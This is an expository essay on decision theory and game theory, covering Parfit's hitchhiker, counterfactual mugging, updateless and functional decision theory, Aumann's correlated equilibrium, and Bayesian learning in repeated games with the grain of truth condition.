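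Parfit's hitchhiker is closer to everyday life. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. In AlephNeil's version, staying in the desert is worth 0 to him, getting to town is worth 10, and paying costs 1. If the driver can tell what he would do, a man who would pay gets 9 and a man who wouldn't gets 0, although anyone already in town does better to keep his money. Unlike the woman who pays Omega, the hitchhiker himself gets the benefit of his policy. The driver could be an ordinary person who is fairly good at spotting liars. Paying is the better policy if she is right more than about 53% of the time.

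Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is about intentions. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She doesn't have to drink it to keep the money, and she may not arrange any outside incentive to drink. By the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and she knows this tonight. It is hard to see how she can intend to do something she expects to decide against. The hitchhiker might plan to pay and then change his mind, but an agent who knows she will reconsider may be unable to form such a plan.

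### Choosing afresh at every step

The standard view is that an agent should do whatever is best given what she now knows, as subgame perfection requires of players in a game. A sophisticated agent of this kind foresees her later choices and makes only plans she will carry out. She knows that she wouldn't pay the driver once rescued, and she is left in the desert unless she can sign a contract that forces her to pay.

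Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance puts pressure on the causal version of this view. A box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. She can take it alone or together with an empty one. She then bets on whether the prediction was correct. Betting that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. These are her total payoffs in dollars:

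| Plan | If it predicted one box | If it predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet on a correct prediction | 125 | −75 |
| Take one box, bet on a wrong prediction | 75 | 75 |
| Take two boxes, bet on a correct prediction | 25 | 25 |
| Take two boxes, bet on a wrong prediction | 175 | −25 |

When she bets, she should clearly bet on a correct prediction. If she foresees this and is confident that the predictor expected her to take one box, she should take one box according to causal reasoning. Yet taking two boxes and betting on a wrong prediction would pay $50 more in either column. Ahmed thinks this destroys the main argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which is that it pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction was.

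Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, accepts that an agent who makes the best choice at each step may not follow the best plan, but denies that this is a flaw. In his view, an agent controls only her present choice and should treat her future choices as if they were another person's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone.

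Newcomb Insurance isn't a very damaging example, because the plan that pays $50 more in each column is a poor policy. People who follow it nearly always lose $25, while those who take one box and bet on a correct prediction nearly always win $125. The hitchhiker is a harder case for Schwarz's position, since people who choose afresh at every step end up in the desert.

### Keeping to a plan because it was the plan

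Edward McClennen argued in 1990 for resolute choice. A resolute agent works out the best plan she could follow and then follows it, treating her earlier decision as a reason to act. McClennen's main argument is practical. A person who always reconsiders must either spend resources on contracts and other devices to control her later self or give up the benefits of the plan, while a resolute person gets those benefits without needing such devices.

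David Gauthier had defended a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His constrained maximiser cooperates with people whom she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. She does better than a cheat only if others can judge her character. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent meets a constrained maximiser who judges her correctly with probability r. If the agent is also a constrained maximiser and cooperates, her expected payoff is 3r. If she is a cheat, it is 5(1 − r) + r. Being a constrained maximiser is better if r is above 5/7.

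Gauthier later added the limit that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker should therefore pay, because his payoff is 9 instead of 0, and the woman who has her million should drink the toxin. But someone whom Omega asks for $100 shouldn't pay, because she would be better off if she had never adopted the policy of paying. The limit is attractive because the agent can always point to something she gained by keeping her word, but it gives up the $4,950, so it isn't dynamically consistent either.

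### Choosing the whole policy from the prior

Updateless decision theory has no such limit. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposes that an agent should think of its choice as fixing what its decision procedure returns for a given input, wherever something runs or predicts that procedure. The agent should then choose the output with the best consequences overall, counting even the possibilities that its observations rule out.

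McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version, which chooses a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs. For every possible f, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. It picks the mapping with the highest value, and when an input arrives, it looks up the answer. Choosing complete mappings helps with coordination. Suppose two copies of an agent see the numbers 1 and 2, and both win a prize if they choose different letters. A single mapping can assign A to 1 and B to 2, but copies that optimise separately might both choose A.

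An updateless agent still uses what it observes. In one of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls without replacement from an urn with five red and five white balls, and before each draw it gives the probability that the ball will be red. It gets the best average score by giving the share of red balls among those left, so after drawing one red ball it answers 4/9. A Bayesian gives the same answers. The two differ only when the agent's output for one input affects what happens after a different input.

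AlephNeil's justification is that the agent should treat an accurate prediction of her choice as another occasion on which she makes it. Counterfactual mugging then becomes a game in which she acts after both heads and tails, and she pays. AlephNeil connects this with the view that all outcomes of a random event occur in parallel worlds. But Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all such worlds, so the agent can't be paying to benefit another self who exists.

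A commenter on Nesov's post makes the argument with a more everyday case. While a man is out, a friend spends $100 on his behalf for one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and the friend asks to be repaid. Many people would feel they owed the money. However, other commenters point out that the man has ordinary reasons to pay, since he has a friendship to preserve and may want similar favours in future.

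Another commenter describes No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If an agent has probability n of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − n) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000n. Refusing is better if n is above about 0.33. An updateless agent has to use its prior value of n even after it has met Omega. This is consistent, but it means the agent's behaviour can depend on beliefs about beings it knows it hasn't met.

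*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that these recommendations would seem less strange if they were presented as a separate principle of "cooperating with your past self". This brings them close to McClennen's view, and lets someone accept the policy without denying that paying Omega makes her worse off.

### Schwarz's case against functional decision theory

Functional decision theory also recommends that the hitchhiker pay. It recommends taking only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summarised a forerunner of the theory as choosing "as though controlling the logical output" of an abstract computation.

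Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds such advice absurd. Suppose a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. Functional decision theorists reply that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but this man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

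This example is weaker if the blackmailer can make mistakes. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability r, a man who would pay loses r dollars on average, and one who would refuse loses 1,000,000(1 − r). Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million predictions. With a less accurate blackmailer, someone who judges policies would pay too. The disagreement remains when the demand is larger or the prediction is nearly perfect.

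Defenders of functional decision theory say that its followers do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on the comparison. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, those known to refuse may do better because they face fewer blackmailers, but the theory would be a bad one to follow if somebody set out to punish its followers. A commenter called artifax replies that no decision theory can protect an agent from being punished for holding it. Artifax adds that a refuser never meets the blackmailer if predictions are perfect, and that if they are merely good, refusers lose less often than they gain. Schwarz agrees that selfish followers of the theory often do better on average, but he thinks a fairer test is to compare how agents do in the same situation, however it arose. This is the old dispute about Newcomb's problem, and neither test can settle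 it without assuming what the other side denies.

Schwarz's Procreation example doesn't depend on choosing between those tests. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So the theory recommends having children. Artifax objects that the story requires an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way, but Schwarz only supposes that the father did. Schwarz also says he can't see any statistical sense in which followers of the theory do better here.

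Schwarz also raises the problem that the theory requires an agent to work out what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If a procedure in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" would imply that the opaque box is empty, and also that it is full. A functional decision theorist needs a way to draw some of these conclusions and not others, and Schwarz points out that *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper he is criticising, doesn't provide one.

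Schwarz argues that refusing blackmail looks sensible because people care about more than money. A proud man who would rather be ruined than submit can refuse on causal grounds, and blackmailers will leave him alone. This explanation handles many real cases, but it changes the man's goals, so it doesn't help an agent that has to pursue the goals it has.

### Believing that one might be the prediction

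Another commenter, dxu, replies to Schwarz that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of himself that the blackmailer is reasoning about. Schwarz says he is sure he is real. Cooper and colleagues show what follows if an agent takes the possibility seriously.

In their model, some parts of the world, such as predictors, have policies that depend on the agent's policy. The agent assigns some probability to being each of them. She sets these probabilities so that the causal benefit of taking an action once is proportional to the change in V from taking it slightly more often. In Newcomb's problem with the smaller payoffs, she thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the prediction. One-boxing loses 5 if she is the real agent and gains 10 if she is the prediction, so it gains 2.5 on average. This is half of V′, which is 5, so her causal reasoning now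 includes the environment's reaction.

The method also works for less accurate predictors. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate her or fill the box at random, so that it is right 75% of the time. She could be the simulation, the real agent after heads, or the real agent after tails. If she considers these equally likely, she has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation. With the original amounts, one-boxing then gains about $332,667 on average.

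Cooper and colleagues extend the result to agents who can make several different observations, as counterfactual mugging requires. The woman whom Omega asks for $100 would think she is equally likely to be the real person after tails or Omega's model of her after heads. Paying costs $100 in the first case and gains $10,000 in the second, so it is worth $4,950 on average, the same as before the coin toss. She therefore pays on causal grounds, even though Omega has told her that the coin landed tails.

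They prove that the policy that is best beforehand is always ratifiable under such beliefs if the other policies change smoothly with hers and, once all the policies are fixed, each random choice is independent of the others. If the other policies change continuously but not smoothly, a series of approximations can still lead to the best policy. If they can jump, there is at least one problem where no reasonable self-locating beliefs support the best policy. Here "reasonable" means that she gives some probability to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

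Even when the conditions hold, policies other than the best one can also pass. In one example, a prisoner plays against a forgetful twin who decides twice and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. The twin's chance of cooperating rises with the prisoner's. Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy, worth about 2.19. Never cooperating, worth 2.08, also passes, and so does cooperating 36% of the time, which is the worst policy available, worth 1.68. A causal theorist with these beliefs can follow the best policy once she expects to, but having the beliefs doesn't ensure that she will come to expect it.

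### When it is worse to know

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent acting alone. If she will choose after seeing o, she can expect

Σ P(o) max U(o, a),

where the maximum is over actions. This is at least as high as what she would get from any single action chosen in ignorance, because she could always take that action whatever she saw.

The proof assumes that nobody reacts to the agent having the information. Suppose a woman owns a painting that is equally likely to be genuine or fake. It is worth $100 to her if genuine and $0 if fake, and in either case it is worth $20 more to a buyer. If neither knows whether it is genuine, she values it at $50 and he values it at $70. They agree on $60, and she gains $10.

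If an expert secretly tells her whether the painting is genuine, she sells a fake for $60 and keeps a genuine painting, which gains her $30 on average. But if the buyer knows that she has seen the expert, he won't pay $60, because she would accept it only for a fake. She would sell a genuine painting only for $100 or more, and at that price she would also sell a fake. The buyer would refuse, because the painting would be worth only $70 to him on average. They can therefore trade only fakes. If the price is $10, she gains $5 on average, which is $5 less than she would have gained without the free information.

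She could still ignore what the expert said and sell the painting for $60 whether or not it is genuine. If the buyer were sure that she would do this, he would pay, and her average gain would be $10 again. But once she knows that the painting is genuine, selling it for $60 loses her $40. To avoid being harmed by the information, she has to be willing to accept that loss, and the buyer has to know that she is.

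### How early should an agent settle its policy?

An updateless agent is such a person, if others recognise it as one. Judged by its own prior, it can't lose by learning something, because it has already decided how to respond. But it must decide while it still knows very little.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) proposes a compromise for an agent that improves its beliefs by calculating. The agent thinks briefly, chooses a policy for how to use whatever it works out later, and then thinks for much longer. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, paying out if the digit is even and asking for money if it is odd. An agent that hasn't yet calculated the digit treats it as a coin toss and adopts the policy of paying. An agent that calculates the digit before choosing a policy, and finds that it is odd, refuses to pay. Choosing earlier therefore lets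 the agent cooperate in more such cases, but the choice relies on cruder beliefs. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and gives no rule for when to choose the policy.

In a comment on Demski's post, Martín Soto argues that no general rule exists. An agent can choose too early, before it has learned enough, or too late, after it has learned too much. It could avoid both mistakes if it knew exactly which information to respond to. But it could know this only by thinking everything through, and so updating on everything, or by having a lucky prior. Adding more stages, in which early versions of the agent instruct later ones, doesn't remove the trade-off.

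The game of chicken illustrates what is at stake. Two drivers head towards each other. One who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each. An agent can commit to going straight, or remain responsive and swerve if the other driver has committed. Suppose the other driver has probability c of having committed regardless of what she does, and otherwise plays a best response to her policy. Committing is worth

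(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−10) = 1 − 11c.

Staying responsive is worth −1, because even a driver who hasn't already committed will see that she would give way, and so will go straight. Committing is therefore better if c is below 2/11, or about 18%.

An agent who starts with c = 0.1 should commit, and one who starts with c = 0.3 should stay responsive. If two agents both start with c = 0.1 and both commit before learning about each other, they crash. Either could have avoided this by waiting to see what the other did, but her prior led her to expect that an opponent would take advantage of her if she waited. Soto agrees with Demski that researchers should study the beliefs people actually have and the situations agents are likely to face, rather than look for a rule that works for every prior.

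## Is Bayesian rationality compatible with game theory?

Each driver in the game of chicken started with a probability, c, that the other had already committed. For more than forty years, economists and philosophers have argued about where a rational player should get such a probability. Some doubt that the standard theory of subjective probability applies to an opponent's choices.

That theory comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state settles everything the agent is uncertain about. A consequence is something that could happen to her, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. Savage's axioms restrict her preferences among acts. The ordering axiom requires her to rank acts consistently, so if she prefers a to b and b to c, she must prefer a to c. Dominance requires her to prefer an act that does better in every state she thinks possible. Savage proved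 that an agent who obeys all the axioms chooses as if she assigned a probability to each state and a utility to each consequence, and maximised expected utility.

Which state obtains must not depend on the act. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2014), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, describe states in terms of factors outside the decision maker's control. If a student deciding whether to study takes "pass" and "fail" as her states, not studying dominates, because in either state she would rather have the evening off. She needs states that describe how her result depends on studying: she would pass either way, fail either way, or pass only if she studied. Studying doesn't change which of these is true, and in the last case she does better by studying.

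Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*, points out a related assumption, that what an agent gets by acting on one piece of information doesn't depend on what she would do given another. His example, which resembles counterfactual mugging, starts with a fair coin toss. After heads, an omniscient angel pays the agent $1 million for choosing an honest life, but only if she would also have chosen honesty after tails. After tails, a demon pays her the same for choosing dishonesty, but only if she would also have chosen it after heads. Always choosing honesty is worth $500,000 on average, as is always choosing dishonesty. Choosing honesty after heads and dishonesty after tails earns her nothing.

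### A probability for the opponent's move

Kadane and Larkey (1982) argue in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that a player should treat her opponent's choice much like any other uncertain state of the world. She should assign a probability to each thing her opponent might do, drawing on psychology if it helps, and then maximise expected utility. On this view, she has no special reason to play an equilibrium strategy.

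A version of the stag hunt in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017) makes this view attractive. Each of two players can go after a stag or play safe. They get 3 each if both go after the stag and 1 each if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 2 and the other gets 0. The game has two pure equilibria, so a player can't decide what to do just by listing them, but she can decide if she has a probability p that the other player will go after the stag. Going after the stag is then worth 3p and playing safe is worth 1 + p, so she should go after the stag if p is above 1/2.

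Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this ignores important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He is right that this information can help. A player who knows that her opponent is rational should not give a high probability to an action that is bad for her opponent whatever happens. But in the stag hunt and in matching pennies, every action is a best response to some belief, so expecting rationality does not rule out any action.

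Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, assume that everyone's rationality is common knowledge. This implies, roughly, that players use only actions that survive repeated deletion of dominated actions. This condition is much weaker than Nash equilibrium.

### Aumann's synthesis

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) set out to show that equilibrium follows from the Bayesian view. In his model, a state describes everything, including what every player does. Each player knows part of the state, including her own action, and maximises expected utility given what she knows. All players share a prior, so they disagree only when their information differs. Aumann proved that their actions must then form a correlated equilibrium.

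In other words, they act as if each were following a mediator's private advice. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends the pair (a, b), and let u be the first player's payoff. She has no reason to disobey if, for every action a she might be told to take and every alternative a′,

Σ p(a, b) [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum is over the second player's actions b. The same must hold for him.

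Aumann's example is a version of chicken in which both drivers get 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, so obeying gives her 7 instead of 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then gives her 4 on average and going straight 3.5, so she obeys. Each driver averages 5, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

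Given what she knows, a Bayesian player chooses an action whose expected payoff is at least as high as that of any alternative. Averaging over all the information that leads her to take action a gives the inequality above. No mediator is needed, because the players' ordinary private information can replace the mediator's recommendations.

Aumann's theorem depends heavily on the common prior, which he acknowledges is the one part of the model that doesn't follow from the Bayesian approach. He thinks that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Without this assumption, almost any outcome is possible. In the only equilibrium of one of his zero-sum games, the first player wins 1 and the second player loses 1. If their priors differ, both can expect to win 3 while maximising expected utility. Since Savage's axioms don't require two people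 to have the same prior, Kadane and Larkey could accept Aumann's theorem and reject the common prior.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality*, argued that Savage's axioms don't make sense for a player in a game, although everyone discussed so far had assumed they do. Mariotti proved that ordering and dominance conflict with some elementary principles of game theory. An invented game between two players shows how such a conflict can arise. She chooses a row, he chooses a column, and her payoff is listed first.

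| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| b | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| c | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

To find out how she ranks two rows, we can take away the third and see what she picks.

- With only a and b available, he does better with Middle than with Right in both rows, so she can rule out Right. Against Left or Middle, a pays her more than b.
- With only b and c, he does better with Right than with Left, so she can rule out Left. Against Middle or Right, b pays her more than c.
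- With only a and c, he does better with Left than with Middle, so she can rule out Middle. Against Left or Right, c pays her more than a.

She therefore prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, which violates the ordering axiom. Each step used only dominance and the principle that a rational opponent won't play an action that is worse for him than another whatever she does.

One of the assumptions has to be dropped. A Bayesian who sides with Kadane and Larkey can drop the principle about the opponent. If she gives each column a probability of 1/3 whichever rows are available, every row is worth 2 and the circle disappears, but she then ignores the opponent's reasons for choosing a column. Mariotti would give up Savage's framework instead. He wrote that "a divorce is required between game theory and individual decision theory", and in *Decisions in games* (Mariotti, 1997) he argued that other foundations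 for game theory are at least as convincing as the Bayesian one.

The response that gives up the least is to keep both principles and stop expecting a ranking to carry over from one game to another. Taking away an option can affect an opponent who knows it is gone, though it wouldn't affect the weather. The three comparisons in the example come from three different games, and she has good reason to hold different beliefs in each.

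Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, take this route and find that the same problem affects the measurement of probabilities. We can measure a person's probability for rain by asking which bets on rain she would accept, but a bet on an opponent's move may change that move. In their example, two players get 7 each if both choose B, 1 each if both choose A, and otherwise nothing, so B is the natural choice. Now give each player a bet that pays 8 if the other chooses A. The bet pays the same whatever its holder does, so it shouldn't affect her choice. With the bets included, both get 9 if both choose A and 7 if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose B gets 8 and the other gets 0. Yet Harsanyi and Selten's theory of how players select an equilibrium recommends B in the first game and A in the second.

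Aumann and Dreze therefore ask a player to rank only the strategies she actually has, the possible outcomes, and lotteries over these. If her ranking satisfies fairly standard axioms, she acts as if she assigned a probability to each of her opponent's strategies. They admit that they can't fully connect this ranking to observable choices, because forcing her to choose between two of her strategies would change the game.

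Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, adopts an alternative from Pierpaolo Battigalli. It adds an exact copy of the player, who bets on how the others will play but can't affect the others' outcomes. The copy's bets reveal the player's own probabilities without disturbing the game. But they reveal only what she expects the others to do in the game as it stands, not how the others would respond if they expected a different policy from her.

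### Predicting one's own choice

Aumann's prior gives probabilities to each player's own actions as well as to everyone else's. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that nobody can deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time. If a woman is sure that she will choose rationally and sees that going after the stag is best, she must give playing safe a probability of zero, which leaves her nothing to decide. Bets can't establish the probabilities of her own actions either, because she can win a bet on her choice by choosing accordingly. Larrouy and Lecouteux quote Levi's view that this approach makes deliberation "vacuous". If he is right, the man in Damascus can't reach a decision by first working out that he has a 0.5005 chance of staying.

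Aumann had anticipated part of this. His model describes the game from the standpoint of an outside observer who doesn't know what anyone will do. It includes a player's own action because the other players are uncertain about that action, and she has to work out what they believe. She bases her beliefs about them on the information that leads to her choice, not on the choice itself. This answers Levi, but it makes the prior hard to interpret as what a player believes before she decides.

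Lecouteux (2018), in *Bayesian game theorists and non-Bayesian players*, concludes that the priors are a mathematical artefact rather than beliefs, and that assuming common belief in rationality amounts to assuming equilibrium play. On this view, Bayesian game theory uses Bayesian language to describe players who are already committed to an equilibrium. Aumann might not have objected much, since he and Adam Brandenburger wrote in 1995 that such a system of beliefs "does not suggest actions to the players" and is a language for talking about them. An observer can still use the theorem to identify which patterns of behaviour fit common rationality and a common prior, but a player deciding whether to hunt the stag needs another source for her probabilities.

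Larrouy and Lecouteux suggest that a player in a stag hunt forms her belief about the other player by imagining herself in the other's place. If she feels optimistic enough to hunt the stag, she may suppose the other player feels the same, so her belief can vary with her own act. But Ellery Eells's argument about Newcomb's problem also applies here. Once she knows how optimistic she feels, her act gives her no further evidence about the other player.

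Frahm objects to another part of Aumann's model, the assumption that players hold the others' actions fixed when they compare two of their own. A state lists everyone's actions, so if a player had acted differently, the state would have been different too. Suppose the common prior in the earlier prisoner's dilemma allows only two states, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting raises her payoff from 3 to 5 if the other's cooperation is fixed, but lowers it to 1 if switching means moving to the other state. Frahm argues that players whose priors agree on what is possible can't be choosing independently, and he uses this to explain how cooperation can be rational.

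For two strangers who choose at the same moment, this goes too far. Their choices can tend to match under a prior without either influencing the other, like the correlation between the parasite and petting kittens. But the assumption Frahm identified can fail. If the other player is a copy of the agent, or has read her policy, his action may well be different when hers is, and Aumann's comparison then leaves out part of the effect of her choice.

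### What a mixed strategy means

In the mixed equilibrium of Aumann's game of chicken, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. When the other driver does this, swerving and going straight have the same expected payoff, 4⅔. A driver who maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to swerve with probability 2/3, or to randomise at all.

A player may still randomise deliberately, as poker programs do. This is sensible if the other side might learn or predict her policy, as in Death in Damascus. Otherwise she gains nothing by it. Aumann notes that a player randomises in equilibrium only to keep the others from deviating. He treats the option of committing to a set of odds as one more action, and observes that it creates no new correlated equilibrium outcomes. That holds when the others can't see the commitment before they move. In Conitzer's game the follower can see it, and committing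 raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5.

Aumann prefers to say that nobody randomises. Each driver knows what she will do, and 2/3 is the probability the other driver assigns to her swerving. We then don't have to explain why anyone would toss a coin, but it is still unclear why the other driver's probability should be exactly 2/3. Aumann finds mixed equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural", because they require players to act as if everyone knew what everyone else believed about them.

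Harsanyi had given a reason for the exact number in 1973. Suppose each driver gets a small thrill from going straight, worth εt, where t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and only she knows it. She goes straight if t is above some cut-off k, so the other driver sees a probability k that she will swerve. If both use the same cut-off, a driver with t = k must be indifferent:

6k + 2(1 − k) = 7k + εk, so k = 2/(3 + ε).

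With ε = 0.1, about 64.5% of drivers swerve, and as ε shrinks the share approaches 2/3. Almost every driver has a strictly best action, but to an observer they appear to randomise with nearly the equilibrium probabilities. Game theorists call this purification.

The difference between these accounts matters when someone can inspect the agent. A driver who tosses a real coin at the last moment stays unpredictable even to someone who knows her whole policy. A driver who acts on a private thrill becomes predictable once someone learns how big the thrill is, and a driver who has already made up her mind becomes predictable once someone learns what she has decided.

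### States as response functions

Replacing the state "pass" with "would pass if she studied" solved the student's problem, and the same change works for games. A state is then a response function, which specifies how the opponent would respond to each policy the agent could adopt, and an act is the choice of a policy.

Suppose the other player in a prisoner's dilemma learns, before he chooses, whether the agent's policy is to cooperate or to defect. He has four possible response functions. The probabilities below are invented.

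| How he would respond | Probability | Her payoff from cooperating | Her payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates either way | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defects either way | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Does what she does | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Does the opposite | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.1, and defecting has an expected utility of 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. Her choice of policy affects what he does, but not which row of the table is true, so Savage's condition holds and expected utility is well defined. Defecting no longer dominates, because cooperating is better in the third row, where he matches her. Suppose he matches her with probability m, cooperates either way with probability g, and otherwise defects either way. Then cooperating is the better policy when 3m > 1 + g.

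The circular preferences are also no longer a problem. A state can specify how he would respond to each set of available rows, so "choosing a when b is the alternative" and "choosing a when c is the alternative" are different acts with different consequences, and she need not value them equally.

This approach requires a much more demanding prior. With two possible replies, there are 4 response functions for 2 policies and 1,024 for 10. If a policy is a probability of cooperating in whole percentages, there are 101 policies and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ response functions. She also gets little evidence about them, because she sees his reply only to the policy she adopts. If she cooperates and he does too, she can rule out the second and fourth rows. She still can't tell whether he is matching her or would have cooperated anyway, so she doesn't know whether defecting would have been better for her.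 Her probability that he is matching her rises from 0.6 to about 0.86, but only because of the prior she started with.

In practice, she has to assume some structure. In Conitzer's game, for instance, the leader can assume that the follower switches from Left to Right once the probability of Down is high enough. She then needs a prior over only one number, the probability at which he switches. If her prior is uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, she should play Down with probability 0.55, just as she should against a slightly careless follower.

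A deeper difficulty arises if the opponent also treats her as a response function, because her policy must then specify how she would answer each of his policies. If each player has two actions, he has 4 rules for replying to her actions, she has 2⁴ = 16 rules for replying to his rules, and he has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules for replying to those. The process never ends, because there are always more rules for replying to a set of policies than there are policies in the set. The two players' lists of policies therefore cannot both include every possible way of responding to the other's list. Hammond finds a similar regress in beliefs about other players' beliefs and regards it as an inevitable part of modern game theory.

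Even two simple rules can be incompatible. If she would do whatever he does, and he would do the opposite of whatever she does, no pair of actions is consistent with both rules.

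## Can Bayesian players learn to predict one another?

A player who can't work out her opponent's policy by reasoning might still learn it by playing him many times. But he is learning about her too. Her best policy depends on what she believes about his policy, and his policy in turn depends on what he believes about hers. If both players are computer programs and each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither finishes, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on.

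*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves that Bayesian players can learn to predict one another if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are actually using. The players repeat the same game forever, see every action, and give later rounds less weight. Each has a prior over the others' policies for the whole repeated game and plays a best response to her beliefs. The others can respond to her past actions but can't see her policy, and she doesn't treat her own choice as evidence about theirs. Under these conditions, everyone's forecasts of future play become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

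Unlike Aumann's theorem, this one needs no common prior, and the players need not know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

### Why a grain of truth is enough

An opponent who keeps learning still follows a fixed policy, even if his actions change in every round. The policy specifies what he would do after every possible history, so it already includes how he will react to whatever he learns.

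Suppose his policy never randomises, and she initially gives it a probability of 1/1000. As with a leader's reputation, whenever he does something she thought had a probability of 1/2 or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability she gives to his true policy. That probability can't exceed 1, so he can surprise her in this way at most nine times. If his policy does randomise, her prior still gives every history at least 1/1000 of its true probability. This limits the total error in her forecasts over infinitely many rounds, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

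The argument doesn't establish when the surprises will come. If he cooperates for a million rounds and then defects, the ninth surprise may come in round 1,000,001.

Accurate forecasts don't quite give an equilibrium, because players may still be wrong about situations that never arise. Kalai and Lehrer therefore change what the policies do in those situations to match what the players believe. The altered policies form an approximate equilibrium and produce almost the same play as the original ones.

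One of their examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player expects the other to have a stopping date. He will cooperate until that date, or until she defects, and then defect forever. The date may also be "never". Take the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), and let each round count for 0.8 times as much as the one before. Suppose she thinks that he will stop in round 10 with probability 1 − p and never with probability p. If she defects in round 9, just before he might, she gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 9 in total. If she keeps cooperating, she expects

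3 + 0.8 × [15p + 4(1 − p)] = 6.2 + 8.8p,

which is higher if p is above about 0.32.

Either way, her best response is a policy with a stopping date. So if both players' priors give weight to every date, each prior has a grain of truth. The players eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever, and each outcome is an equilibrium.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding tit-for-tat to the list of possible policies is enough to make the example fail. The best reply to tit-for-tat can be to alternate between defecting and cooperating, as in the earlier example. Alternation isn't on the list, so the other player assigns it zero probability.

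### Why the condition is hard to meet

No prior lets a player learn to predict every possible opponent. For any method of forecasting an opponent's next move, there is an opponent who always makes the move that the method considers less likely, so the forecast never gives his actual move a probability above 1/2. A player therefore needs some reason to think that her opponent won't choose a policy that she can't learn to predict.

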